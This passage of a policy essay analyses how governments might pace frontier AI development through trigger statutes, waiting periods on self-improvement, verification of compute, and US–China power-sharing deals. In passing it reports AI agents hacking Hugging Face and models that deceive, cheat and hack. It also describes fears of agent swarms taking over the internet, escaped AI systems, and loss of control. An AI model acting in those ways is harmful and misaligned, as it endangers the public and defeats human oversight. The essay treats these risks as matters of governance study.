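A second trigger based on a different measure would make the clause harder to evade, but any single measure of capability has faults too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits based on how well a model predicts text before its later training. According to IT之家, such a limit would have caught OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so a trigger based on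 test scores could take effect late.

Incidents are easier to recognize, but a law triggered only by deaths will usually take effect too late. Anthropic's framework follows SB 53, which counts loss of control as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so its definition would be a better trigger.

### Powers that wait to be used

A government could also abuse emergency powers that Congress created for AI. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposal for this reason. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish an American company over a contract. But the government might want to take the same actions quickly in a real emergency.

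The National Emergencies Act shows how hard it can be to take such a power back. The Act, passed in 1976, originally let Congress end a president's emergency by a vote of both chambers. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress had to pass a law, which the president could veto. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the measure and the House failed to override the veto.

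An expiry date instead puts the burden on the president, who needs Congress's agreement to keep the power. Automatic triggers make it harder for officials to protect a favored company by never declaring that it has met the condition. Neither safeguard helps if the government controls the evaluators, so evaluators should be able to publish their findings and take them to court.

### The five questions applied

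| Question | Company's if-then commitment | Trigger statute | Power delegated to an agency | Building capacity first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to set up | Weeks or months | Months or years to pass, then days to take effect | Months or years to pass, then about four years for an ordinary rule | Months for reporting, years for hiring and secure testing |
| Who must agree | The company | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | The same, and courts must accept the delegation | Congress for money and new reporting powers |
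| When the chance expires | Once rivals make the promise too costly | Once AI passes the point at which the rule was meant to start | Once AI advances faster than the agency can write rules | Years before the government needs the staff |
| If AI advances faster | The company may tighten its promise or drop it | It takes effect sooner, if the measure still works | Officials can update it, if the law gives them a fast procedure | Officials know more but may lack the power to act |
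| Can people undo it? | Yes, the company can | Yes, by a new law or through expiry | Yes, but a president can veto a law that removes the power | Yes, at the cost of the money spent |

A trigger statute would still have to get past Trump. It needs the same votes as any other AI law, and at most it could make some of them easier to win. If AI keeps advancing at about today's pace, building capacity first is probably better, because Congress would have time to use what officials learned. In the fast case, an agency could keep up only if Congress had already given it powers and short deadlines. In the explosive case, the only kind of legislation that could take effect in time might be a rule already in law, with evaluators already inside the companies. Congress would have to pass it before knowing which case it faced, and the best argument for doing so is that a trigger that never fires has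 only modest downsides.

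## Can AI development be slowed to give institutions time?

Institutions would also have more time to adapt if AI advanced more slowly. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities increase, without necessarily stopping development. Proposals range from holding back a finished model for a few weeks to an international ban on building more capable ones.

| Proposal | What it restricts | What can continue |
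|---|---|---|
| Delay in release | Public access to a finished model | Training, and the company's own use of the model |
| Speed limit | How soon a new model can help build its successors, or how far capabilities can rise in a given period | Training and release, at a slower rate |
| Pause at a chosen capability level | Training or using models beyond that level until developers meet set conditions | Work on less capable models, and safety research |
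| Halt | All development of more capable models, usually including the computing power it would need | Use of existing models |

Delaying a new model's release can protect the public from misuse, but it does little about an intelligence explosion, because the feedback loop of AI systems doing AI research runs inside the company. A delay could even leave institutions worse informed, since outsiders would learn later what the best systems can do. A speed limit on research by AI systems would act directly on the feedback loop.

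Limits on computing power are relatively easy to define because officials can count chips. But an intelligence explosion driven by better software could run on chips a company already owns, so a ban on buying more would not stop it. A fixed cap on the size of training runs would restrict capabilities less each year as training became more efficient.

### From a petition to a proposed law

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July by employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. It asked for this because competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone and the tools for slowing everyone at once do not exist. The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its 1,171 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI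 and Meta AI.

More than 1,300 people had signed by the time Fist and Khan examined the argument in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They divide it into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and the ability to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. They are unsure how soon full automation will come, so they recommend preparations that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

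*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) called for slowing AI development. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that hacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, shared safety standards and limits on progress among companies in democracies, and agreements with authoritarian governments where compliance could be checked.

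Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners first proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behavior that safety researchers needed to study. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could use extra time well. He believes that even a year or two more before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

A year or two would also be enough time to complete a treaty as quickly as New START or pass a state law like California's SB 53, but not to finish the average US federal rule.

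Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five principles for a federal law that Amodei set out in his second essay, published on November 30.

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine models and can block their release, training or internal use.
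3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can help develop later frontier models, with an exception for safety work. An agency can extend the wait.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without matching improvements in safety.

The thresholds would amount to pauses at chosen capability levels, but Amodei proposes no figures for them. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause. Diario TI contrasts this with Anthropic's draft law, leaked in October, which would have overridden state laws.

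### How much a waiting period would slow the loop

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The waiting period would slow the feedback loop by lengthening each cycle. If a new model has to wait 60 days before doing any research, each cycle takes at least 60 days, however fast the model works.

The next table assumes that each trip doubles software quality, which now takes about four and a half months. The figures are upper limits because they leave out the time needed to develop and train each model.

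| Waiting period | Fastest pace the loop could reach, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 9.8 times |
| 60 days | 2.3 times |
| 90 days | 1.5 times |

On these assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow explosive growth to below the pace of the fast case, in which progress rises to three times today's pace. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, would allow almost a tenfold speed-up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait.

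Companies could weaken the limit by improving each new model more. If each were four times as good as the last instead of twice as good, the figures in the table would double. Companies could also release a series of slightly better models, none of which counted as much more capable, or describe ordinary research as safety work. Evaluators would therefore need to see what a company's models were working on, and the law would have to count small improvements together.

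### Who supports a slowdown

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September plan, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Altman had told his staff a few days earlier that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other companies.

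President Trump rejected the idea at once. He called the warnings "a hoax" and argued that the United States must stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins." Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs most of the advanced chips AI companies use, also dismissed the risks as overblown. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. He told them that if their unreleased models were frightening, they could slow down without anyone's permission.

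Sacks is right that no law prevents a company from slowing down alone, but a company that does so may fall behind. An agreement between competitors to limit their progress could break antitrust law, which is why Amodei wants the government's help. The Los Angeles Times reports that Altman thinks companies can start work on safety without an antitrust exemption.

In Congress, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushed regulation could benefit China, while California Democrat Ro Khanna called for a full pause on self-improving AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw developing or deploying superintelligence, TheWrap reports. When Amodei published his five principles, Casar replied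 that slowing down was not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's principles. The plan argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control a system that nobody understood, even if it shared human values. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

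The main difference is that Amodei would have a government agency decide, while OpenAI relies on standards agreed among companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

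China's Foreign Ministry and state media were hostile to Amodei's plan but not to cooperation in general. A critical opinion column, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition." The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook." China's AI safety framework nevertheless warns of an accelerating trend toward self-improving AI.

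The objection has some basis in the plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants tighter limits on chip exports to China and better protection against the theft and copying of American models. These measures would let American companies slow down without losing their lead, but they give China a reason to see the proposal as an attempt to keep it behind.

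### What companies have delayed

OpenAI was the first to slow down, pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its Astra model might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company also expects staff to stop suspicious activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In September it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

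Besides pausing general releases, Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) also reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that dozens of technical staff have moved from capabilities research to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. Amodei says the training delay is due to extra safety work, not an incident.

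Google does not appear to have slowed down, even though its leaders support pacing AI development. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

The delays may also have served the companies' commercial interests. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, raising $81 billion. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst quoted by TheWrap, argues that investors are paying for its reputation for safety. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A major stock index was also adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

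Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's October share prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Because a false statement there could have had legal consequences, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. But outsiders never saw the original schedule, and two new Claude models came out ten days before the share sale. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough for it to resume.

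A company's financial motive makes its word weak evidence of how much it has slowed, and voluntary delays will probably be shortest when they cost the company the most. The motive does not make the argument for pacing wrong. Six weeks is also very little time for a legislature to act.

### The case for stopping

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, wants governments to prepare for a halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compare four futures: an international halt, a US government project to win the race, light regulation like today's, and countries sabotaging one another's AI projects. They think all except the halt carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

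Barnett and Scher first want governments to build an "off switch," meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development internationally. Governments could build it while they still disagreed about whether to use it, and Barnett and Scher do not assume that they would agree to a halt today.

The best argument for a halt is that nobody knows at what capability level people would lose control of AI. Under a speed limit, companies would still reach that level, only later. Pausing at a chosen threshold works only if the threshold is low enough and the tests are accurate. If a mistake could be irreversible, stopping well short of the danger is safer than trying to stop just before it.

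A halt would also be intrusive. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, which would otherwise make the training limit ineffective.

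A long slowdown would be less absolute. *AI 2040: Plan A* presents the course preferred by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027*. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had used the term "Plan A" for a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race and allows perhaps ten years for safety work. Ten years is longer than the average federal rule or OSHA standard takes, so most domestic institutions could adapt. Unlike a delay of a few months, it would also leave time to correct a failed first attempt.

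Others would save the pause for the start of an intelligence explosion, before most of the acceleration. Researchers could then study systems close to the dangerous ones and use them for safety research. Politicians would have better evidence, and a leading company might have to give up only a few months' lead.

The right moment to pause AI development is hard to recognize because fast and explosive growth look alike at first, and much of the evidence would be inside companies. A government that wanted to pause at that moment would need to already have the legal power to do so, a measurable trigger and a way to check compliance.

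Amodei opposes a full pause even now, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable." He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz complains that this leaves unclear whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country. He and MIRI disagree mainly about what is politically possible if he would, and about how dangerous AI is if he wouldn't.

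### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI would delay its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay could lead to many deaths. A narrow speed limit would delay these benefits less than a halt, because hospitals could use a new model while its developer was barred from using it to build the next one.

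The risks could also be smaller than supporters of pacing think. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies. They expect the kinds of harm those technologies caused, such as inequality, and prefer to make society more resilient. Their argument is strongest against a permanent ban and weakest against registers and inspections, which would also reduce uncertainty about who is right.

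Slowing down might let rivals catch up. Amodei estimates that the best American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay by the leader would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a one-year pause by the United States alone would use up all of it. Amodei answers that stricter chip controls could preserve the lead, but they would take time to work and would not affect model weights that Chinese companies have already published.

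Pacing could also entrench the leading companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies from one country would write the rules for everyone while protected by an antitrust waiver. Exempting small companies would help, but it would not stop the largest ones from shaping the rules that newcomers would later have to meet. A public agency should therefore set the limits, and smaller companies should be able to challenge them.

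That agency could abuse its power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The government's export order against Anthropic in June shows why controls on officials matter. A power to block training is even more dangerous, because officials could use it before the public knew that a model existed. Requiring written findings, court review and expiry dates would reduce the risk but not remove it.

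**Slowing AI development now could make a later acceleration steeper.** Altman argued this in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. If AI takes over research early, when chips are scarcer, fewer copies of it can run at once. Research then accelerates from a slower starting pace, and its peak pace is lower if the supply of chips limits experiments. If developers wait while chips accumulate, the starting pace is faster.

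In the worked example of a tenfold speed-up, if doubling the research workforce doubles the speed of research, progress would reach ten times its starting pace about 23 months after full automation. If a two-year pause began just before full automation and the stock of chips doubled during it, progress would reach that pace about 10 months after full automation. The pause would still delay this point from month 23 to month 34, counting from the start of the pause, but institutions would have less than half as long to watch the acceleration and respond.

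The argument is therefore good against a pause that lets chips accumulate, but weaker against one that also limits how many chips companies can later use for AI research. It also depends on institutions learning more from watching an acceleration than from preparing for it. The opposite is more likely for measures with long lead times, such as treaties and inspections.

### Checking that everyone complies

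Verification, or checking that the parties to a rule or agreement are keeping it, is harder for some restrictions than for others. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, and inspectors enforcing a halt could look for large training runs, which would be banned. A limit on the speed of development is harder to check, because permitted and forbidden research could use the same model on the same chips.

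*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat several at once. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies.

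In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the company would later give inspectors a record of the data and code it had used. Inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same snapshots. They would also have to account for the country's other chips, because the company could otherwise use those for forbidden training.

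Governments could start some of this now by requiring companies to register chips and report sales, rewarding whistleblowers, interviewing staff and sending inspectors to data centers. Large sites are hard to hide because one with 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts of power, and satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment. Embedded evaluators already work at Anthropic.

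Monitoring devices would take longer, because each country would have to be sure they did not leak its secrets to the other. Features built into chips would probably take years to become common, since companies would still have millions of older chips without them.

Better software would make every method less reliable. At about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 32,000 H100 chips 90 days. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to a sixth each year, a 90-day run could reach the same result with about 5,400 chips after one year and 900 after two. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of chips. At ten times today's pace, the fall from 32,000 chips to 900 would take less than two and a half months.

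An agreement to slow AI development would be easier to verify if it began while dangerous systems still required giant sites, because inspectors have a much better chance of finding a few dozen of those than thousands of small ones. If it began later, it would depend on finding nearly every hidden cluster. Starting early could also slow the research that makes small sites dangerous.

### Talks between the United States and China

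The United States and China have held a few talks on AI. Officials discussed its risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrow, required little of either side, and included no way to check compliance.

The White House took steps toward an incident hotline with China during a state visit in September 2026, and Amodei welcomed them. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. But it does not limit what either country builds, and it works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

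A hotline can at least be set up quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement on June 20, 1963, and the line was running ten weeks later. But the Soviet Union did not accept extensive American inspections of its missile sites until a treaty signed in 1987.

Amodei expects AI agreements to be harder to reach the more they restrict, according to the Los Angeles Times. He thinks the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, a speed limit on AI self-improvement harder still, and a substantial slowdown or pause the hardest. He argues that each country would give up little strategic advantage by accepting a speed limit, much as Cold War treaties capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

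The comparison with missiles is weaker in one respect, because a country with slightly fewer missiles could still retaliate, while a country slightly behind when an intelligence explosion began might fall very far behind. Each side would therefore want strong evidence that the other was complying. A rival might also demand a guaranteed share of the leader's gains, which would require a different kind of agreement.

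Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA* reports that Xi has called for more international cooperation and raised the idea of a world pact on AI governance. He also urged countries to promote open source, which would be hard to combine with a slowdown because nobody can reliably withdraw published model weights. China and the United States could begin with what is easy to check, as the test ban negotiators did in 1963. They could register their largest data centers and limit the biggest training runs, and leave smaller experiments for later talks.

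### The five questions applied

| Question | Voluntary delay in release | Waiting period in US law | Pause at a capability level in US law | International halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to set up | Days | Months or years to pass, then months to place evaluators | The same, plus time to agree on thresholds and tests | Probably years, for both the treaty and its verification |
| Who must agree | The company | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | The same | The United States, China and other countries with many advanced chips |
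| When the chance expires | Once the model is public or someone steals its weights | Once companies automate research where evaluators cannot see it | Once AI passes the chosen level | Once a dangerous training run needs too few chips to detect |
| If AI advances faster | It still limits public misuse, but not internal research | It still slows the loop, unless companies make bigger jumps | It works only if tests keep up | Efficiency gains weaken limits on chips and training |
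| Can people undo it? | Yes, at once | Yes, by a new law or through expiry | Yes, but progress may then jump | Yes, but stored-up chips could cause a rush |

The waiting period does best on the fourth question. If a new generation of models takes a year to build, a 90-day wait makes the loop about a quarter longer. If it takes two weeks, the same wait makes the loop more than seven times as long. The rule slows development only slightly at a steady pace and most during an explosion, so nobody has to predict which will happen. Its weakness is political, since it needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

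An international halt to AI development would give institutions the most time, but it would also take the longest to prepare, and better software is shortening the time left to do so. Governments that start preparing only after an intelligence explosion begins will almost certainly be too late. Registering chips and testing monitoring devices now would keep a halt possible, and would also help governments enforce a limit on the pace of development if they never agreed to stop.

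## Can rivals agree to share power before anyone has won?

China is unlikely to accept limits that would leave the United States permanently ahead, and the United States would refuse the reverse. In a power-sharing agreement, rivals try to get around this by committing in advance that whoever gains most from advanced AI will leave the others a guaranteed share of power, resources or security.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that rivals can agree to share power only early on. In their example, the United States and China agree that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, so both could gain by signing. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share.

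### The arithmetic of an early deal

The range of deals rivals would accept depends on how they value a share of power. Suppose a share is worth its square root, so that all power is worth 1 and a quarter of it is worth a half. This reflects the idea that the first portion matters most to a country, because it secures survival and prosperity. A guaranteed 20% of power is then worth about 0.45, more than twice as much as a 20% chance of all power, which is worth 0.2.

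Suppose each side values a share of power at the square root of that share. A leader with an 80% chance of winning everything then values the race at 0.8, so it would accept any guaranteed share above 64%, because the square root of 0.64 is 0.8. A rival with a 20% chance would accept anything above 4%. Together they need 68%, which leaves 32% to bargain over.

| Leader's estimate of its own chance | Rival's estimate of its own chance | Least the leader accepts | Least the rival accepts | Left to bargain over |
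|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 5% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | Nothing |
| 90% | 50% | 81% | 25% | Nothing (6% too little) |

In the first four rows, the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks as the winner becomes clearer. In the last row, overconfidence rules out a deal while the race is still open. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 140%, so at least one is too high, but each side would refuse what the other could offer.

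Russia and Japan were in a similar position before their war of 1904. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) recounts that Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Russia refused Japan's repeated offers of compromise because it did not think Japan would dare to fight. Japan could not correct this belief, because Russia would have dismissed a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

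AI rivals would have the same difficulty. A country could prove its strength by showing its rival its best unreleased model, but that might help the rival catch up. Evaluators that both sides trust could reduce the problem by confirming what a model can do without revealing how it works.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that value rises with the square root of a side's share. If value were proportional to share, the leader would need at least 80% and the rival at least 20%. Those shares add up to the whole, so the slightest optimism on either side about its chances of winning would rule out a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to create so much wealth that a leader should much prefer 80% of it to an 80% chance of all of it. Their argument is more convincing for wealth than for military power, because a country with a fifth of the world's military power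 may not be able to keep its share.

A shared risk of disaster makes agreement easier. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence could lead to war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, or an extreme concentration of power inside the winning country. Informed and rational states would therefore prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if they expected others to. If racing carries a 10% chance that both sides end up with nothing, and value is proportional to share, the leader would accept as little as 72% and the rival as little as 18%, which leaves 10% to bargain over. If value instead grows with the square root of share, a 3% risk of disaster is enough to make a deal possible between the overconfident rivals in the table.

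But the risk from racing makes rivals more willing to accept a deal only if the deal removes that risk. If two countries promised to share the gains and then raced exactly as before, the danger would be the same with or without the agreement, so it would not change what terms either would accept. A country that is sure of a decent share has less reason to cut corners, but a power-sharing agreement still works best alongside a limit on the pace of development.

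### Why the loser might not believe the promise

The calculation assumes that the promised share is certain. But a country that has won would no longer accept the same deal, and its rival can foresee this before signing. Fearon describes this kind of commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because the promiser will later gain by breaking it, as one of the main reasons rational states go to war.

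He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. People often keep promises because they will need each other's cooperation again, but a gunslinger who kills his rival no longer needs his cooperation or has to fear his retaliation. A country that expected superintelligence to give it permanent dominance would have just as little to fear from a rival it had cheated.

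Powell (2006) shows that Fearon's different kinds of commitment problem share one basic mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. When power shifts slowly, countries can adjust their bargain in small steps, but an intelligence explosion would leave little time for that. If China followed the same path as the United States six months behind, the gap at today's pace would equal six months of progress. After the United States had spent six months moving ten times as fast, the gap would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

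A country that expects to fall so far behind may be tempted to attack first, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that it would. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence would also be slow to negotiate.

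The United States has broken a promise of this kind to a close ally. In September 1944, President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, New York, to continue full collaboration between their countries on atomic energy after the defeat of Japan. Britain had contributed scientists and early research to the bomb. In August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country. Roosevelt had died by then, and most of the legislators who passed the act did not know about the agreement because it was secret. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

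Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a country's behavior today reveals little about what it would do with far more power, and that its leaders and their aims may change. The McMahon Act illustrates both difficulties. The usual way to make a promise believable is to attach a penalty to breaking it, for example by publicly staking the country's reputation on it. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and the penalty would have to outweigh everything an aggressive government could gain from dominance.

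Patell and Guest conclude that a believable promise is hard to make if everyone is certain that the United States will gain such power. But adversaries will be unsure whether AI can provide that power, whether the United States will gain it first, and whether the United States would use it against them. A promise may then only need to make attacking the United States look like the worse choice.

The square-root example shows roughly how much trust a deal requires. Suppose a rival gives up a 20% chance of winning for a promised 20% share, and expects nothing if the leader breaks its word. The deal benefits the rival if it thinks the leader is at least 45% likely to keep the promise. A rival with an even chance of winning and a promised share of 36% would need to be 83% sure. Partial trust may therefore be enough when one side is clearly behind, but near-equals need the strongest guarantees,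 even though they have the most to gain from a deal.

### Hostages, shares and published rules

A promise to share power is stronger if the other side can hurt whoever breaks it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centers and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. The supply chain is already partly spread out. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines that nobody else can yet supply. Either country could cut off an American project that shut it out.

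This leverage weakens as chips accumulate. A country that already had enough of them could continue an intelligence explosion through better software, and an embargo would take months or years to hurt. The leading country's data centers abroad provide stronger leverage because the host government can cut their power the same day. But the leader would still control its data centers at home, so a deal would have to ensure that these were too few to sustain the explosion on their own. None of this helps China unless some of the foreign data centers are on its territory, which American export controls are designed to prevent.

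Shared access to frontier systems would keep other countries from falling far behind. Access through the internet is as easy to withdraw as to grant, and the June 2026 export order cut off users in allied countries. Giving those countries the model weights would be a much stronger guarantee because it can't be undone, but it would also spread any dangerous capabilities the models had.

A foreign government or pension fund that owns part of an AI company shares in the wealth if the company succeeds. But its stake is worth only what the courts and government of the company's home country allow. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. China will have noticed that a claim held in a rival's financial system is not secure.

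Companies can also pledge to give away part of an extraordinary profit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed such a pledge for profits so large that they formed a substantial part of the world economy. The pledge is easy to sign because it costs a company almost nothing at the time, but it is harder to keep. In 2019, for example, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled it. In October 2025, when investors valued the company at about $500 billion, it replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept control and received a valuable stake of about 26%, but it gave up its claim to nearly all of an extreme windfall.

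A different approach is to build the promise into the AI. Developers already publish descriptions of how their models should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if countries could check that a model followed such a description, they could better judge the threat it posed, and treaties would be easier to make. A model might, for instance, refuse to help attack another country's government. But inspectors cannot yet reliably establish what a model will do in situations they have not tested. Even if they could, the developer could train a different version after they left.

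Advanced AI may eventually solve part of the commitment problem. Two countries could verifiably program their automated militaries to obey a treaty, or let an AI system that both had inspected enforce it. But this technology is likely to arrive late in an intelligence explosion, when one side may already know it has won, so some form of agreement has to hold until then.

### A project with several owners

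Rivals that cannot trust each other to share a finished system could build it together. The best-developed proposal for doing so comes from Forethought, the research organization that published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and is modeled on a satellite network.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States, which could have built a communications satellite system alone, chose to share one. In 1964, the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements creating Intelsat. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, which it could get only with some European support. For certain decisions, this fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block them forever. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered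 the globe by 1969.

Intelsat's negotiators agreed quickly because there were few of them and they left the hardest disagreements for later. The United States got control at the start in return for a promise to renegotiate, which it kept. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its vote at 40% and ended an American company's right to manage the system. The members privatized Intelsat in 2001, after competition from other networks had eroded its purpose.

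A successor proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), applies this structure to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire existing AI companies to do the project's work.

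The United States would hold 52% of the equity and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut them all down. If engineers can make it work, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could unlock them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

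These safeguards are much stronger than a promise, but they would not rule out a takeover by the host. A model has to be decrypted to run, and troops can take over a data center on their own soil and disconnect a switch. The safeguards would make such a takeover visible and leave the host with half the computing power.

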